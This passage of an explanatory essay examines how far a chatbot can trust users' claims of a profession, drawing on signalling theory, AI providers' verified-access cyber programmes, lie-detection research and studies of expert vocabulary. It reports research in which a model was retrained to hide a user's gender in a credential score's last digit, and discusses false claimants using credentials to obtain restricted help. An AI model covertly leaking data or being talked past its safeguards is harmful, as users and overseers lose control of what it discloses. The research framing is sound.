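This works only because education costs the more productive workers less. If every user in the safe game had to fill in a form that cost them 1, locksmiths and burglars would both do it, since the procedure is worth 2 to each. If the form cost 3, neither would. A *costly signal* is an act that is harder or more expensive for a false claimant than for a genuine practitioner, and here it would have to cost a locksmith less than 2 and a burglar more than 2. (Test questions about the trade are a popular candidate.)

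A signal can fail when dishonest people stand to gain more than honest ones. If the safe holds £20,000 and the locksmith is earning £100 for the visit, a £200 fee would put off the locksmith but not the burglar.

Signals can also be wasteful. If Spence's two groups are the same size and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average of 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones get 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so everyone is worse off.

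### What happens when a cue is rewarded

Writing like a locksmith was once a costly signal of sorts, because locksmiths could do it without effort and other people had to study. Suppose that all locksmiths write fluently about locks, and that the effort false claimants need to learn to do so is spread evenly from 0 to 4. If fluency earns them nothing, they have no reason to learn. If it earns them the full procedure, worth 2 on the same scale, the half who need less effort than that will learn, and fluency has a likelihood ratio of 2. If a chatbot can write the message, the effort falls to a tenth, or at most 0.4, so every false claimant writes fluently and the ratio is 1.

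Something similar has happened to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a price and a short written proposal. Before language models were widespread, workers who put more effort into an application tended to tailor their proposals better to the job, and were more likely to complete the work successfully. Increasing tailoring by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to involve less effort.

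Galdin and Silbert separated this from other effects of AI by simulating the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool became available on a large online labour platform. The fall was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. Employers began to rely more on workers' job histories, which are harder to produce on demand.

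Employers can eventually see whether the people they hire do good work, and in Spence's model they use this feedback to correct their beliefs. A chatbot's developer rarely learns whether a user was really a locksmith, so the chatbot could keep giving weight to fluent prose long after it had stopped being useful evidence.

### Checks outside the conversation

A developer has to look outside the conversation for a signal that no chatbot could write. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals can apply for access to models that block less of their work. Individuals must provide a government photo ID and describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. They can get only the lowest of three tiers, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Organisations that test systems by attacking them can apply for a higher tier. A testing firm might qualify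 with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw.

Anthropic recommends evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This fits Spence's condition well, because an established firm already has its accreditation and only has to send a link, while an impostor would have to earn accreditation or tamper with the registry. Either could make a LinkedIn profile in a few minutes.

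Under the programme, Anthropic also considers the purpose of the work and who it is ultimately for. In-house attack teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic normally requires data retention so that it can look for misuse. At every tier, approved users still can't get help with extortion, denial-of-service attacks or any request with a stated malicious intent.

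OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief reports that individuals can verify their identity, that companies can apply as teams, and that users in higher tiers can request a more permissive model. Approved organisations may not extend their access to outside customers, and OpenAI removes the usual limits on their liability under the programme's terms. Unlimited liability seriously threatens an established business but not a shell company with no assets.

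Some clinical services ask doctors for a licence or registration number, but the number is weak evidence on its own if anyone can copy one from a public register.

Applications like these suit people who regularly need restricted help. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days and for the attack-testing tier within two weeks. A similar scheme for locksmiths would be of little use to one who needed help while already at a customer's home.

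### Credentials from a person's own records

Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, propose a way for people to prove things about themselves from records they already have. The user lets a program on protected hardware log in to their accounts, such as those with a bank or online shop. A language model on that hardware reads the records and writes a conclusion, which the program signs. The recipient can see the conclusion and where the data came from, but not the records. Years of orders from trade suppliers might support a locksmith's claim, although they didn't test professional licences. They ran their attacks on a score for electronics expertise, which a small open model worked out from people's Amazon purchases.

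A cheat can't change old purchases but can make new ones. Breckenridge and colleagues simulated this with histories of 20 purchases, worth about $550 on average. Without an attack, the model's scores differed from reference scores by three leading models by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Adding up to $20 of carefully chosen purchases raised the gap to 1.24 points, and a budget of $100 raised it to 1.75. An attacker who could insert any text could distort the score much further for free, so requiring real purchases makes cheating more expensive. But $20 isn't much, and Breckenridge and colleagues expect that better attacks could do more damage.

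They also tested whether the recipient could use a credential to learn something the user hadn't agreed to share. They retrained the model to encode the user's gender in the last digit of a score out of 100, while keeping the score close to its original value. The digit revealed the gender correctly 55–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A credential that included a written explanation, such as a few lines of evidence about a locksmith's work, would probably leak more, because a sentence can vary in many more ways than a score.

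## How accurately people detect lies from words

Most people who mention a job to a chatbot will never go through a check of that kind, so the model has only their words to judge by. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people detect lies. In the usual experiment, some people tell truths and lies, and strangers judge which is which.

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no lie-detecting equipment and no training from the experimenters. In a typical study, 41 judges assessed 16 messages lasting just under a minute each. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across groups of judges, but it varied most where there were few judgments, so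 luck probably explains much of the spread.

We can treat a judge's verdict as a cue and calculate its likelihood ratio. Judges believe 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so being believed has a ratio of 61/53, or about 1.15. Being disbelieved has a ratio of 39/47, or about 0.83. Of the 1,000 people who say they are locksmiths, 600 are telling the truth. The probability that one of them is a locksmith would rise from 60% to 63% if a typical judge believed them, and fall to 55% if the judge didn't.

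### Truth bias and the share of lies

Half the messages in most of these experiments were lies, yet judges called about 56% of all messages true. *Truth bias* is the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence or the base rate warrants. It makes judges more accurate on truths than on lies, so their overall accuracy depends on how many lies they meet. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives a formula that he developed with Hee Sun Park:

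accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Based on Bond and DePaulo's figures, judges would be right about 60% of the time if 95% of statements were true, and about 48% if only 10% were. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* describes three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 people, in which accuracy did rise in a straight line with the share of honest messages.

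Judges don't become more skilled as the share of truths rises. If 95% of statements were true, someone who believed everything would be right 95% of the time, which is far better than 60%. Even among the self-described locksmiths, 40% of whom are lying, believing everyone would be right 60% of the time and a typical judge only 55%. A model that accepted every claim would therefore make fewer mistakes than a model that judged claims as well as people do. (Whether it should act on the claims is a separate matter.)

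*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data and considers what follows from the near-universal use of equal numbers of truths and lies. Of the 384 groups of judges in the original data, 343 faced an even split. The 54% figure therefore describes a setting in which half of the statements are lies, which few people encounter in daily life.

The reanalysis starts from truth-default theory, Levine's explanation of why people are so trusting. According to Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people presume that others are honest until something triggers suspicion, and usually the thought of a lie doesn't occur to them. This leaves them open to occasional deception but serves them well overall, because most people are honest most of the time. The health authority staff who for years gave out records to callers like "Dr. Burnett" behaved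 much as the theory would predict.

Street, a critic of the theory, argues that because the available cues are so weak, people make an informed guess based on context rather than believing by default. If he is right, truth bias should fade when people know that lying is common. Levine reports that his subjects leaned towards belief even when he had made them highly suspicious. This favours Levine's account, although a suspicious student in a laboratory may still expect most people to be honest.

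Both accounts suggest that a model should start from the base rate. Language models don't necessarily share the human bias. In one of 12 studies described by MSUToday (2025), AI judges caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

Judges might do badly because they rely on the wrong cues, or because liars give few cues to find. Hartwig and Bond's *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) compared these explanations in four meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). It used the lens model, in which a judge can't observe a lie directly and has to infer it from cues. The model compares how strongly each cue correlates with actual lying and how strongly it correlates with the judge's belief that someone is lying. If judges relied on the wrong cues, the two sets of correlations would differ.

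The cues judges relied on were fairly similar to the cues that accompany lying. Across cues, the correlation between the two sets was 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Judges were most likely to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent or ambivalent. Eye contact had little to do with whom they disbelieved, although people often say that liars avoid it. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely use the wrong cues and that the cues are weak. They expect more progress from making liars and truth-tellers behave differently than from teaching judges what to look for.

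Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, criticises the lens-model approach for treating cues as independent, when they come in bundles that create an overall impression. But he agrees that the cues are weak, and says they tend to look weaker as evidence accumulates. A 1981 meta-analysis found that liars' voices were higher-pitched than truth-tellers' by 2.26 standard deviations, but by 2003 the estimate had fallen to 0.21.

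Levine has another explanation for why judges do slightly better than chance. He thinks most people lie well, but a few lie so badly that almost anyone can catch them. Suppose judges always catch the bad liars and believe 61% of everyone else, honest or not. They would catch 47% of all lies if only about 13% of liars were bad at it. If this is roughly right, most false claimants will show nothing useful in their manner, and catching a clumsy one doesn't show that a model would catch the rest.

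Several weak cues can be more informative together. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, examined how well combinations of cues could separate lies from truths, and Matsumoto and Hwang (2020) give the resulting accuracy as nearly 68%. If accuracy were 68% for both truths and lies, the likelihood ratio would be 68/32, or about 2.1, and a favourable result would raise the probability that a self-described locksmith is genuine from 60% to 76%. That is about as useful as the invented figure for trade vocabulary used earlier. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, describe 70% as the theoretical maximum for combined cues.

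### Professionals and training

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which professionals who encounter lies at work, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, assessed the same messages as ordinary people. The professionals were no more accurate. Across the wider set of studies, they were a little more sceptical, calling 52% of messages true, compared with 56% for other people.

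The evidence on training is more mixed. Brennen and Magnussen describe an experiment in which eight hours of training raised experienced American police officers' accuracy from barely above chance to about 90%. However, much of the evidence for that method comes from a single laboratory. They also point out a weakness in many training studies. Judges who see a series of statements gradually learn what is normal for that series, so they can tell when one is unusually short or vague, whereas a police officer with a single statement has nothing to compare it with.

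Even a method that separates groups of liars from groups of truth-tellers can do badly on individuals. In Criterion-Based Content Analysis, one of the most widely used such methods, a trained person scores a statement for features such as unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Using an optimistic estimate of how well the method works, Brennen and Magnussen report that a threshold that catches 95% of lies also misclassifies 75% of true statements as lies, while one that misclassifies only 1% of true statements catches fewer than 9% of lies.

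If the method worked equally well on the 1,000 self-described locksmiths, the first setting would flag 380 of the 400 false claimants and 450 of the 600 real locksmiths. The second, stricter setting would flag at most 36 false claimants and six real locksmiths. Being flagged at the stricter setting is therefore strong evidence of a lie, but at least 364 false claimants would pass. A model could likewise give some cues a lot of weight when they appear and almost none when they don't.

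### How much detail a statement contains

The best-supported verbal cue is detail. People describing something they experienced can remember places, times, objects and conversations. Liars have to invent these, and a sceptic could check each one. In Levine's review, truth-tellers gave more detail than liars, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations across 24 studies. Answer length, which researchers had studied 49 times, made almost no difference.

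Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, tested a rule for judging statements by detail alone. Participants using it rated how detailed a statement was from 0 to 10 and had to call it true if they rated it 6 or higher. In all three studies, with 109, 88 and 144 participants, people who used the rule were more accurate than people who judged however they liked. Verschuere and colleagues had earlier found the same result with written statements, and in their experiments the rule was also more accurate than judgments based on several cues.

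In the first of the three studies, some participants read the statements and others watched them on video, and those who watched did no worse. In the other two, Lob and colleagues also used videos in which truth-tellers looked away and liars held the viewer's gaze. The rule still helped, but it didn't fully protect participants from being misled.

These results are hard to reconcile with Hartwig and Bond's view that judges already use roughly the right cues, because telling such judges to use only one cue should not help much. Judges may notice how detailed a statement is but give too much weight to less reliable impressions.

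People's stated beliefs about verbal cues to lying are unreliable. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people about 17 verbal cues, 10 of which earlier research had found to be valid. As a group, the participants recognised only two of the 10, coherence and inconsistencies, and had no clear view about the amount of detail. Each then watched, heard or read eight short accounts of unpleasant experiences, half of them invented, and judged whether they were true. They classified 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies correctly, an average of just under 50%. People who knew more about the cues gave true accounts slightly higher credibility ratings, but they were no better at recognising lies.

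The detail rule would be difficult to apply to credential claims. "I'm a locksmith, and a customer has lost the combination to her safe" would score well below 6, so a model using that threshold would class nearly every honest user as a liar. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the details needed for a question about a safe, such as the make and model, are printed on the safe, where a burglar can copy them as easily as a locksmith can.

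### Consistency with what

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* reports four meta-analyses, each covering a different kind of consistency, based on 52 studies and about 4,370 participants. Within a single statement, liars contradicted themselves slightly more than truth-tellers, as many people expect, but the difference was fragile and came mainly from rare outright contradictions. When people gave their account more than once, liars were as consistent as truth-tellers. For groups of people telling the same story, the evidence was inconclusive. The only large difference was that liars' statements matched other evidence less well.

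The table compares these cues with detail. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen truth-teller would look more truthful on each cue than a randomly chosen liar, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. A value of 50% means the cue is useless.

| Cue | Difference in standard deviations | Truth-teller looks more truthful | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency between statements | 0.05 | 51% | *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* |
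| Consistency within a statement | 0.22 | 56% | Same |
| Amount of detail | 0.30 | 58% | Levine |
| Amount of checkable detail | 0.49 | 64% | Brennen and Magnussen |
| Amount of detail in alibis | 0.94 | 75% | Lob and colleagues |
| Consistency with other evidence | 1.38 | 84% | *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* |

A model shouldn't read much into a user who mentions 20 years in the trade and later says "nearly 18", or into one who tells the same story perfectly each time. An outright contradiction matters more, because if a user claims to be a locksmith in the first message and says in the ninth that they have never worked with locks, at least one of the statements is false.

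Comparing a story with outside evidence works best when the interviewer reveals the evidence late or gradually, after the other person has committed to the story. A police officer may have camera footage to compare with an alibi, but a chatbot usually has no such evidence about its user. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may have something similar, such as a question last month about how to change a basic door lock, but someone else in the household may have asked it.

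### An experiment on lying about a job

Most of this research concerns lies about events, opinions or feelings. *The Lies we Live* (Jupe, Vrij and colleagues, 2016) is the closest experiment to a false credential claim, because it studied people lying about their occupation. It tested whether liars avoid details that someone could check. "I sent an email at 3.30pm" is checkable because the email would be on a server, but "I lit a cigarette as I crossed the road" is not.

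The participants were 31 people in full-time work, aged 18 to 61, whom the researchers knew as friends or acquaintances. Nine taught or lectured, nine were administrators or secretaries, and the others included two pilots, an engineer and a probation officer. Each received £20 and gave three interviews:

- In one, they told the truth about their job.
- In another, they claimed a job that they had picked from a list, which included hairdresser, vet and accountant.
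- In the third, they claimed a job that the researchers had picked because the participant had said they knew very little about it.

Participants knew at least a week ahead which jobs they would have to claim. Some looked the job up online or in the phone book, a few rehearsed answers, one talked to somebody who did the job, and one went to a workplace to watch. The interviewer, who didn't know anyone's real occupation, asked everyone to describe their workplace, recall an experience that stood out, go through a typical day hour by hour, and describe something that had happened at work in the past week.

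Someone who didn't know which interviews were truthful then counted the checkable details. True accounts contained 75.1 on average, lies about a chosen job 75.7, and lies about an unfamiliar job 67.2. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Checkable details made up about 94% or 95% of all details in each condition. When Jupe and colleagues analysed each of the four questions separately, none distinguished liars from truth-tellers.

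With only 31 participants, the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference. For the unfamiliar job, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 fewer checkable details in a true account than in a false one to about 21 more. The result for the chosen job is more discouraging, since the lies contained slightly more checkable details than the true accounts did. Someone who lies about their profession can likewise choose a trade they know something about, such as locksmithing.

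Jupe and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Nobody had told participants that checkable details mattered or would be checked, and in earlier experiments such a warning had encouraged truth-tellers to provide more of them. Liars could also describe their real office, colleagues and kitchen and lie only about what they did there. In an interview reported in Dolan's *Study highlights the difficulty in detecting identity deception* (2017), Jupe said that someone lying about a large part of their identity has a lot of material to draw on, unlike a suspect who has to account for a particular hour.

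The questions were also about working life in general. Almost anyone with a job could describe a desk or a typical Tuesday, but far fewer could explain how a vet chooses an anaesthetic for a rabbit. The experiment shows how easily people can invent a plausible working day, but not whether they could answer questions that depend on professional knowledge.

### From the laboratory to a typed chat

A chatbot that reads typed messages can't judge a voice or face, but this probably makes little difference to how well it detects lies. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who read transcripts did about as well as people who heard the speaker, with or without video, and better than people who saw silent video. Bogaard and colleagues also found no difference in accuracy between transcripts, audio recordings and videos. But the transcripts in these studies record speech, often in answer to questions,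 whereas someone typing to a chatbot can delete a sentence, look up a term or start again.

That extra time probably favours the liar. Across 24 comparisons, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly less accurate, by 0.14 standard deviations, when people had prepared what they would say. The effect may be larger when the liar can use a search engine or have a second chatbot write the message.

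Chat messages also contain less to judge. The accounts that Bogaard and colleagues used averaged about 250 words, and participants still did no better than chance. A credential claim may be three words long. A long conversation offers more material, but much of it may be unrelated to the user's job.

The share of people who lie about their profession in a chat is unknown. Jupe and colleagues cite an estimate that 40–70% of job applicants lie or embellish on their CVs, but stretching a job title is very different from inventing a profession. Bond and DePaulo point out that liars who can choose their targets should pick the most trusting ones, so if a chatbot becomes known for believing people, its share of false claimants may rise.

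Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching someone tell it. Levine reports that they usually learn about it later, from evidence or a confession, which a chatbot seldom gets.

A chatbot has one advantage over the judges in these experiments: it can see what the user wants, and therefore what a false claim might be meant to obtain. Bond and DePaulo note that the experiments hide the speakers' motives and give judges no chance to gather more information. Participants lied because a researcher asked them to, so knowing what they stood to gain would have helped a judge very little. A likelihood ratio between about 0.8 and 1.2 for how honest a user generally seems would be consistent with the human results. The content of the request could be much stronger evidence, and the 54% figure doesn't limit how strong it can be.

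## Professional vocabulary as a cue

A message about a safe can sound like a locksmith's in several ways:

- The user may know textbook terms, such as "relocker", a part that blocks the bolts if someone attacks the lock.
- The user may use workplace shorthand, such as "S&G" for Sargent and Greenleaf, a company that makes safe locks.
- The user may apply a term correctly to the job in hand. A locksmith might suspect that a relocker has fired, whereas someone who had only seen the word might ask for the relocker's combination, which doesn't exist.
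- The user may mention what another locksmith would want to know, such as whether the dial still turns freely, and leave out what every locksmith takes for granted.

An outsider can copy textbook terms from a glossary in a minute and pick up shorthand from a trade forum in an evening. Using those words correctly is harder to fake because it depends on the particular job, such as which safe a locksmith is opening. Knowing what to mention and what to leave out should be the hardest to fake, since a false claimant can't look up a detail without knowing that it matters. However, readers who don't know the trade can notice technical words but not missing details.

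### Experts and lay people in search logs

Search engines record what very large numbers of people type, so their records are useful for studying differences in wording. *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (White, Dumais and Teevan, 2009) compared experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science. According to Sobha and Hauff's *The Effects of Domain Expertise on a User's Conversational Search*, the experts in that study used about 50% more words from specialist lists. If that means an expert's query was one and a half times as likely to contain such a word, the word has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The lists contained textbook terms. The medical list, for example, was an online encyclopedia with 3,535 entries.

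The comparison also depends on who counted as an expert. *Exploiting Health Related Features to Infer User Expertise in the Medical Domain* (Palotti, Hanbury and Müller, 2014) points out that White and colleagues treated people as medical experts if their searches led to PubMed, a database of medical research. About a third of PubMed's users are lay people.

Palotti and colleagues instead used the logs of two medical search engines, one built for patients and one for clinicians, and assumed that each was used by the people it was built for. The logs covered 92,111 users of the first and 279,506 of the second. A program matched each query against medical dictionaries and calculated 28 features of each user's wording. These included how often the user named symptoms, diseases and remedies, what share of the words were nouns, and how familiar the terms were to the public. "Heart attack", for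 instance, scores 0.8 for familiarity on a scale where 1 is very easy.

Clinicians made up 75% of the users, so labelling everyone a clinician would have been right 75% of the time. A classifier that used only query length was right 76% of the time, and one that used the 28 wording features was right 87% of the time. The wording classifier correctly identified 95% of the clinicians but misclassified 35.5% of the lay people as clinicians.

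By these figures, clinical wording has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 (95 divided by 35.5) and lay wording about 1/12. If the same ratios applied to the self-described locksmiths, professional wording would raise the probability that a user is a locksmith from 60% to 80%, and lay wording would lower it to 11%.

Taking the classifier's results at face value would overstate how well vocabulary works as a cue. The lay people were honest searchers who had no reason to sound like doctors. The classifier judged each user on all their queries, about four per person on the patients' site and nearly seven on the clinicians', while a model may have only one message. Many people also searched the patients' site in French or Spanish, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell languages apart.

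### Wording in conversations

In chats, the groups seem to overlap more. In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) gave each participant a short story, such as one about photographing birds at a nature reserve. Participants then talked to an automated shopping assistant to find the camera, bicycle or other product that best fitted their story. Before the task, they judged 30 factual statements about that type of product. Kostric and colleagues called the top fifth of scorers experts and the bottom fifth novices, so their "experts" were knowledgeable shoppers and not necessarily professionals.

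Across 515 conversations, experts mentioned an average of 9.01 specific attributes, such as disc brakes, and novices mentioned 6.80. But experts also wrote more, averaging 10.68 messages of 17.3 words, compared with 9.87 messages of 14.0 words for novices. Multiplying these averages gives about 185 words per expert and 138 per novice, so both groups mentioned roughly 4.9 attributes per 100 words. When participants described what they wanted, specific attributes made up 62.6% of the experts' phrases and 59.8% of the novices'. The rest were intended uses, such as daily rides to work. The experts' higher count therefore seems to come mostly from writing more, and a talkative novice could easily match it.

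Kostric and colleagues also had several language models read the conversations and sort the participants into novices, intermediates and experts. The most accurate model was right 52.4% of the time, largely because it kept answering "intermediate". Roughly 60% of participants should fall between the novice and expert cut-offs, so giving that answer every time might have been just as accurate. Current models are much stronger than those tested and would probably do better, but they can't detect differences in expertise that don't show in the messages.

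Sobha and Hauff ran a smaller test in which 25 people researched questions in medicine, finance and computer science through a chatbot. They found no significant difference between experts and novices in the use of technical terms, but with only four to six experts in each subject, they could easily have missed a real difference.

In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo rate users' expertise in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general AI assistant, from June 2024. Based only on the users' messages, it rated 63.9% of users as novices, 5.2% as proficient and 1.6% as experts. Nobody checked the users' occupations, so an accountant who typed a plain question about tax would have counted as a novice. Experts may have mostly asked about subjects other than their own, or they may not have bothered to sound like experts. They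 had little need to, since GPT-4 Turbo rated 77% of Copilot's replies as proficient or expert, far above the level of most users' messages.

### Fluency without the ability to do the job

Some outsiders learn a field's language so well that its members can't pick them out. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this fluency *interactional expertise*. Practitioners normally have it, but a person can also have it without being able to do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans argue that people acquire it through long conversation with practitioners. They also propose a "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that someone who has learned only the language could, in principle, do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. If they are right, a sufficiently fluent false claimant could pass as a practitioner in any conversation. Collins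 and Evans call the hypothesis a bold conjecture and accept that it may be wrong.

Collins is himself the best-known case. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime), and from the mid-1990s he spent much of his time among them. He couldn't do the calculations or help to build the detectors. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) describes a test in which a specialist asked Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist seven technical questions. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing one set was his. Seven couldn't tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

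The test left out some things that would have given him away. Collins and Evans say that it banned mathematical questions and avoided personal ones, such as who had supervised his PhD, and that editing removed obvious signs of style before the judges saw the answers.

Still, Collins could do much more than repeat terms. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, about whether the project was ready to build its large detectors. Barish said that a small prototype had already reduced noise far enough, and that the greater length of the new detectors would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of increasing the light in the detector that the large version would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that power recycling could bring new sources of noise, though he thought dealing with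 them would be routine engineering. Collins knew not only the term, which anyone could find in a textbook, but also that it exposed a gap in Barish's argument.

In 2015 Collins took a second test, with eight new questions. This time other people answered too, and several groups marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from specialists | Average mark from social scientists new to the subject |
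|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Other physicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists clearly separated the first two rows from the last two, but markers new to the subject scored everyone about the same. So expert wording is much better evidence for a reader who knows the field. A language model has been trained on far more physics than a social scientist has read, so its judgments may be closer to the specialists', at least where practitioners have written down what they know.

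### Who can spot a pretender

Researchers have used similar imitation games to study other groups. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the Cardiff team's account of a game in which judges couldn't distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision. The team attributed this to colour-blind people spending their whole lives among people who talk about colour.

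In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a road, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges assessed the transcripts one at a time. Like the judges in lie-detection experiments, they tended to believe what they read, and they were right 59% of the time.

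Blind judges were better than sighted ones at recognising sighted people who pretended to be blind. The published estimates imply that a typical blind judge accepted about 83% of genuine accounts and 50% of pretenders' accounts, so an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. For sighted judges who rarely met blind people, the figures were about 69% and 52%, a ratio of 1.3. A blind judge's rejection was more informative than an acceptance, with a ratio of about 0.35.

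The sample accounts suggest what the blind judges may have noticed. A blind participant described using the straight part of the kerb to line up with the crossing, and relying on cars in the nearest lane as a shield against turning traffic. A sighted pretender mentioned listening for traffic, waiting for the beeping signal and feeling for the lines with a cane. Neither account used specialist terms, but the blind participant knew which details matter at a junction.

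The accounts by blind people were also much longer, averaging 338 words against 184 for the pretenders. So practitioners don't always leave more unsaid than outsiders do. A locksmith who asks a colleague a question can keep it short because both know the basics. When asked to describe the job, the same locksmith may include far more than an outsider would think to invent.

### Practitioners who sound like lay people

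Many genuine practitioners would do badly if a model judged them by their vocabulary. A Polish locksmith in Leeds may know every part of a lock by its Polish name and describe it in English as "the small metal piece behind the dial". An apprentice may know half the terms. An experienced technician may call a part by a nickname or catalogue number because they have never needed the textbook word. Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate knowledge from language proficiency or from how much a person likes to write, and a model reading one message can't either.

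Usage also varies by country. British nurses say paracetamol and adrenaline for the drugs that American nurses call acetaminophen and epinephrine. A reader who knew only the American names might mistake a British nurse for a patient.

People in the same profession also don't all share a specialist vocabulary. The other physicists in Collins's second test worked in the same department as the specialists, yet they scored only two points more than the social scientists. If one of them had told a chatbot "I'm a physicist" and asked about gravitational waves, the wording would have been unconvincing even though the claim was true. Vocabulary can also go out of date. Collins marked the specialists down on one question because he remembered the main reason for building a detector underground as it had stood ten years earlier, before specialists changed their view. A nurse returning to work after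 a long break could make the same sort of mistake.

Other practitioners use plain language with a model. A locksmith at a customer's home might type "customer lost combo, what now" and expect the model to infer the rest. Some may also have found that technical words can make a model refuse.

Treating plain wording as a sign of lying would therefore mostly harm immigrants, apprentices and people in a hurry. It would also catch fewer liars than the search-log figures suggest, because someone who invents a profession has a reason to sound like a professional. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of genuine locksmiths write plainly to a chatbot but only 40% of false claimants do, because the rest have worked on their wording. Plain wording would then be slight evidence *for* the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25.

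### Lay people who sound like practitioners

A person who has had diabetes for 20 years may talk about it as fluently as a nurse, though they probably lack a nurse's fluency about other diseases. They have spent years talking with doctors and nurses, which is how Collins and Evans think interactional expertise develops. Hobbyist lock pickers, medical students, and the spouse of a safe engineer may also know much of a profession's language.

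Most amateurs who are fluent in a profession's vocabulary have no reason to lie about who they are, and they count as false claimants only if they claim to hold the job. But false claimants can choose a profession they know something about, so these amateurs are likely to be more common among false claimants than among the public.

Someone falsely claiming a profession no longer needs any background in it, because a chatbot can write the message. Collins, Grote and colleagues argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) that people take fluency as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs, and that language models now produce that fluency on demand. Galdin and Silbert found that a well-tailored proposal on Freelancer.com stopped predicting good work once such tools had spread.

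A chatbot may be less good at judging what matters in practice. Collins and colleagues asked several models whether gravitational-wave detectors could pick up an unusual type of wave. Some made suggestions that ignored basic practical facts, such as that nobody can turn a large detector to face another direction. The researchers also asked for a journal article about an invented discovery, in which a black hole 1,000 times the Sun's mass merged with a neutron star ten times the Sun's mass. Only one or two models noticed that neutron stars can't be that heavy, and none noticed that the waves' frequency would be too low for the detector to pick up.

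These were difficult questions, and Collins needed decades of contact with the field to write them. Newer, stronger models may make fewer such mistakes. Such errors help expose a false claimant only if the model reading the message can recognize them when the model writing it could not. If both were trained on the same published text, they may have the same gaps, and the reading model would miss the mistake too.

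### How much weight vocabulary can bear

Textbook terms and shorthand should have a likelihood ratio barely above 1 when someone lying about their profession would think the answer worth a minute's effort. They may count for a little more when few people would bother to lie, as with a question about how to price a job.

Professional terms used correctly alongside well-chosen practical detail are better evidence than the terms alone. A genuine practitioner might be about twice as likely as a false claimant to write such a message. A ratio of three would probably be too high, since Palotti and colleagues found 2.7 when nobody was pretending, and blind judges' acceptance of an account gave a ratio of only about 1.6. Several correct terms in one message still count as a single cue.

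Plain wording should count for almost nothing, either for or against the claim. A clear mistake about something basic, such as asking for the relocker's combination, counts more heavily against it, unless translation or a typing error explains the mistake. Such mistakes are rare, and they become rarer as more people have a chatbot check their messages.

Even a ratio of 3 would raise the probability that the user is a locksmith only from 60% to 82%. Under the earlier assumptions about purpose, the probability of a harmless purpose would rise only from 91% to 95%.

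## Whether a practitioner would ask the question

A fluent message can still contain a question that seems wrong for the job. If a self-described locksmith asks what a relocker does, a sceptical reader may think that no real locksmith would need to ask. The reasoning usually runs like this:

- A locksmith would already know the answer.
- A locksmith who had forgotten it would check a manual or ring a colleague, not ask a chatbot.
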